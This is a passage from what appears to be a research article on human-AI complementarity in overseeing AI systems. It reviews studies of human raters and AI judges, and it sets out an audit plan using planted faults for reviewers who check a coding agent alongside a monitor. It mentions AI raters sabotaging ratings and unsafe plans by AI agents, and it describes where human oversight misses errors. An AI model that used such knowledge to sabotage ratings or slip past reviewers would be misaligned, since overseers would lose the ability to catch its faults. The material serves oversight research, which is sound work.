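|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Guo and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-14B, as the judge to simulate human decisions. They conclude that decision-makers failed to extract much of the available information, and suggest training as one remedy. The experiment shows that Qwen3-14B made poor use of the features, but it gives no direct evidence about whether people would do the same or benefit from training.

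The same model had also written the feature descriptions, so it may have interpreted them more easily than a person would, or repeated mistakes that a person would have noticed. It also had no private information, so the example can't test whether decisions reveal what a human auditor knows.

The levelling off after three features doesn't depend on the simulated decisions, but an ideal judge had only two models to tell apart, so it could exploit any difference between them, including differences unrelated to toxic comments. More test texts wouldn't fix this. To test whether the features help with a model nobody has seen before, researchers would need many models of each kind.

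The small gains may also understate how useful the features would be in practice, because an auditor can examine many outputs from the same model. If the errors were independent, an auditor who judges single texts correctly 54% of the time would be right about 79% of the time by taking a majority over 101 texts.

### Complementarity as a goal of oversight

*Amplified oversight* means using AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems that are better than people at the task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that it should aim for complementarity between people and AI, and they give three reasons to keep people involved. People may retain abilities that AI lacks, which would make a combined human and AI check harder to game. Human values change, so people will have to say what they want in new situations. And AI raters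 might one day sabotage the ratings.

An audit of decisions can test the claim that people have abilities the AI lacks. The argument about values mainly supports having people choose the payoff function. The argument about sabotage could justify a human check even if the check made ratings slightly less accurate on average.

Jain and colleagues tested their approach on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, compared with 87.7% for an AI that could search the web. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of raters was right more often than the AI (71.3% vs. 60.5%). Using the raters' vote for those sentences and the AI's judgment for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

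Accuracy rose to 91.3% when raters could see the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its verdict. In an earlier comparison on the same 280 sentences, this kind of help raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right and did not reduce it when the verdict was wrong. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict together made people more likely to repeat its mistakes.

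Some of the rise to 91.3% may have come from practice, because that experiment was open to people who had taken part before. When practised raters worked without help in a later round, their combined accuracy with the AI was 90.3%. Showing them the evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and showing them the AI's full output reduced it. The researchers also chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the improvement, so the gain could be smaller on new sentences.

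Results on other tasks are less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that combining human and AI judgments improved on the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. On 8.9% of items, people were right and the AI was wrong.

Shi and colleagues found more room for people to correct the AI on safety tasks, but AI help seemed to reduce it. Without help, committees of three were right on 36.7% of the items that the AI model Claude Sonnet got wrong. Committees that could see three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on only 20.6%. The share of all items on which people could correct the AI thus fell from 12.7% to about 7%, although the committees' overall accuracy hardly changed. Committees with AI help also recognised fewer of the unsafe plans by AI agents (81.2%, compared with 89.7% without help). Shi and colleagues caution that differences between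 the groups may explain part of these results.

There is still some reason to use people as the second check. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between human and AI errors, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two leading AI models. But an auditor who collects only decisions people made with AI help may miss much of the independent information people can provide.

### An audit plan for the code reviewer

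Before the audit, the team should define what counts as a fault, agree on a range of payoff functions, and record the versions of the coding agent and the monitor. It should randomly assign changes to reviewers within each queue, and randomly vary whether reviewers see the monitor from the start, after an initial decision, or not at all.

| What to collect | Which test to run | What the team may report if the result is positive |
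|---|---|---|
| Unaided decisions on planted faults and sound changes with the same monitor score | ExpertTest, with both changes in a pair going to the same reviewer | The reviewers have information about this kind of fault that the score lacks |
| Doubts, reading times and outcomes for a random sample of approved changes | Whether doubts or times predict faults among changes with the same score | The reviewers may know more than their decisions reveal |
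| Unaided decisions, monitor scores, and outcomes for random samples of approved and rejected changes | The benchmark with and without the decisions, on cases not used to fit the models | The decisions could add this much value to the monitor, for this range of payoffs |
| Final decisions and outcomes in the randomised groups | Payoff with the monitor, compared with reviewers alone and the monitor alone | The assisted reviewers did or did not achieve complementarity with this version of the monitor |

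With planted faults, the first test needs far fewer changes. For the reviewer who rejects 40% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones, a clear result took 2,000 pairs of ordinary changes. If 100 planted faults are each paired with a sound change, this reviewer is expected to reject only the faulty change in 36 pairs and only the sound one in 6, which takes 200 changes in total. A team of ten reviewers could spread the planted faults over several thousand ordinary changes so that they don't stand out, and remove them before release.

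The planted faults should resemble past incidents, including some that depend on undocumented knowledge such as the billing quirk. If they are too obvious, the team will learn only whether reviewers are paying attention. The team also shouldn't use the catch rate for planted faults to estimate how many real faults reviewers catch, because real ones may be much harder to spot.

If the first test finds nothing despite plenty of informative pairs, the team may say that the reviewers' decisions added little information about these faults, but not that the reviewers know nothing, particularly if their doubts or reading times still predict faults.

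When the team gets a new monitor, it can run the monitor on the stored changes and repeat the first three tests using the reviewers' old unaided decisions, provided the monitor's developer didn't train it on those changes. The last test needs new decisions, because reviewers may respond differently to the new monitor. A new coding agent requires more work because it may make different kinds of mistakes. The team will need a fresh sample of changes and new unaided decisions on them.
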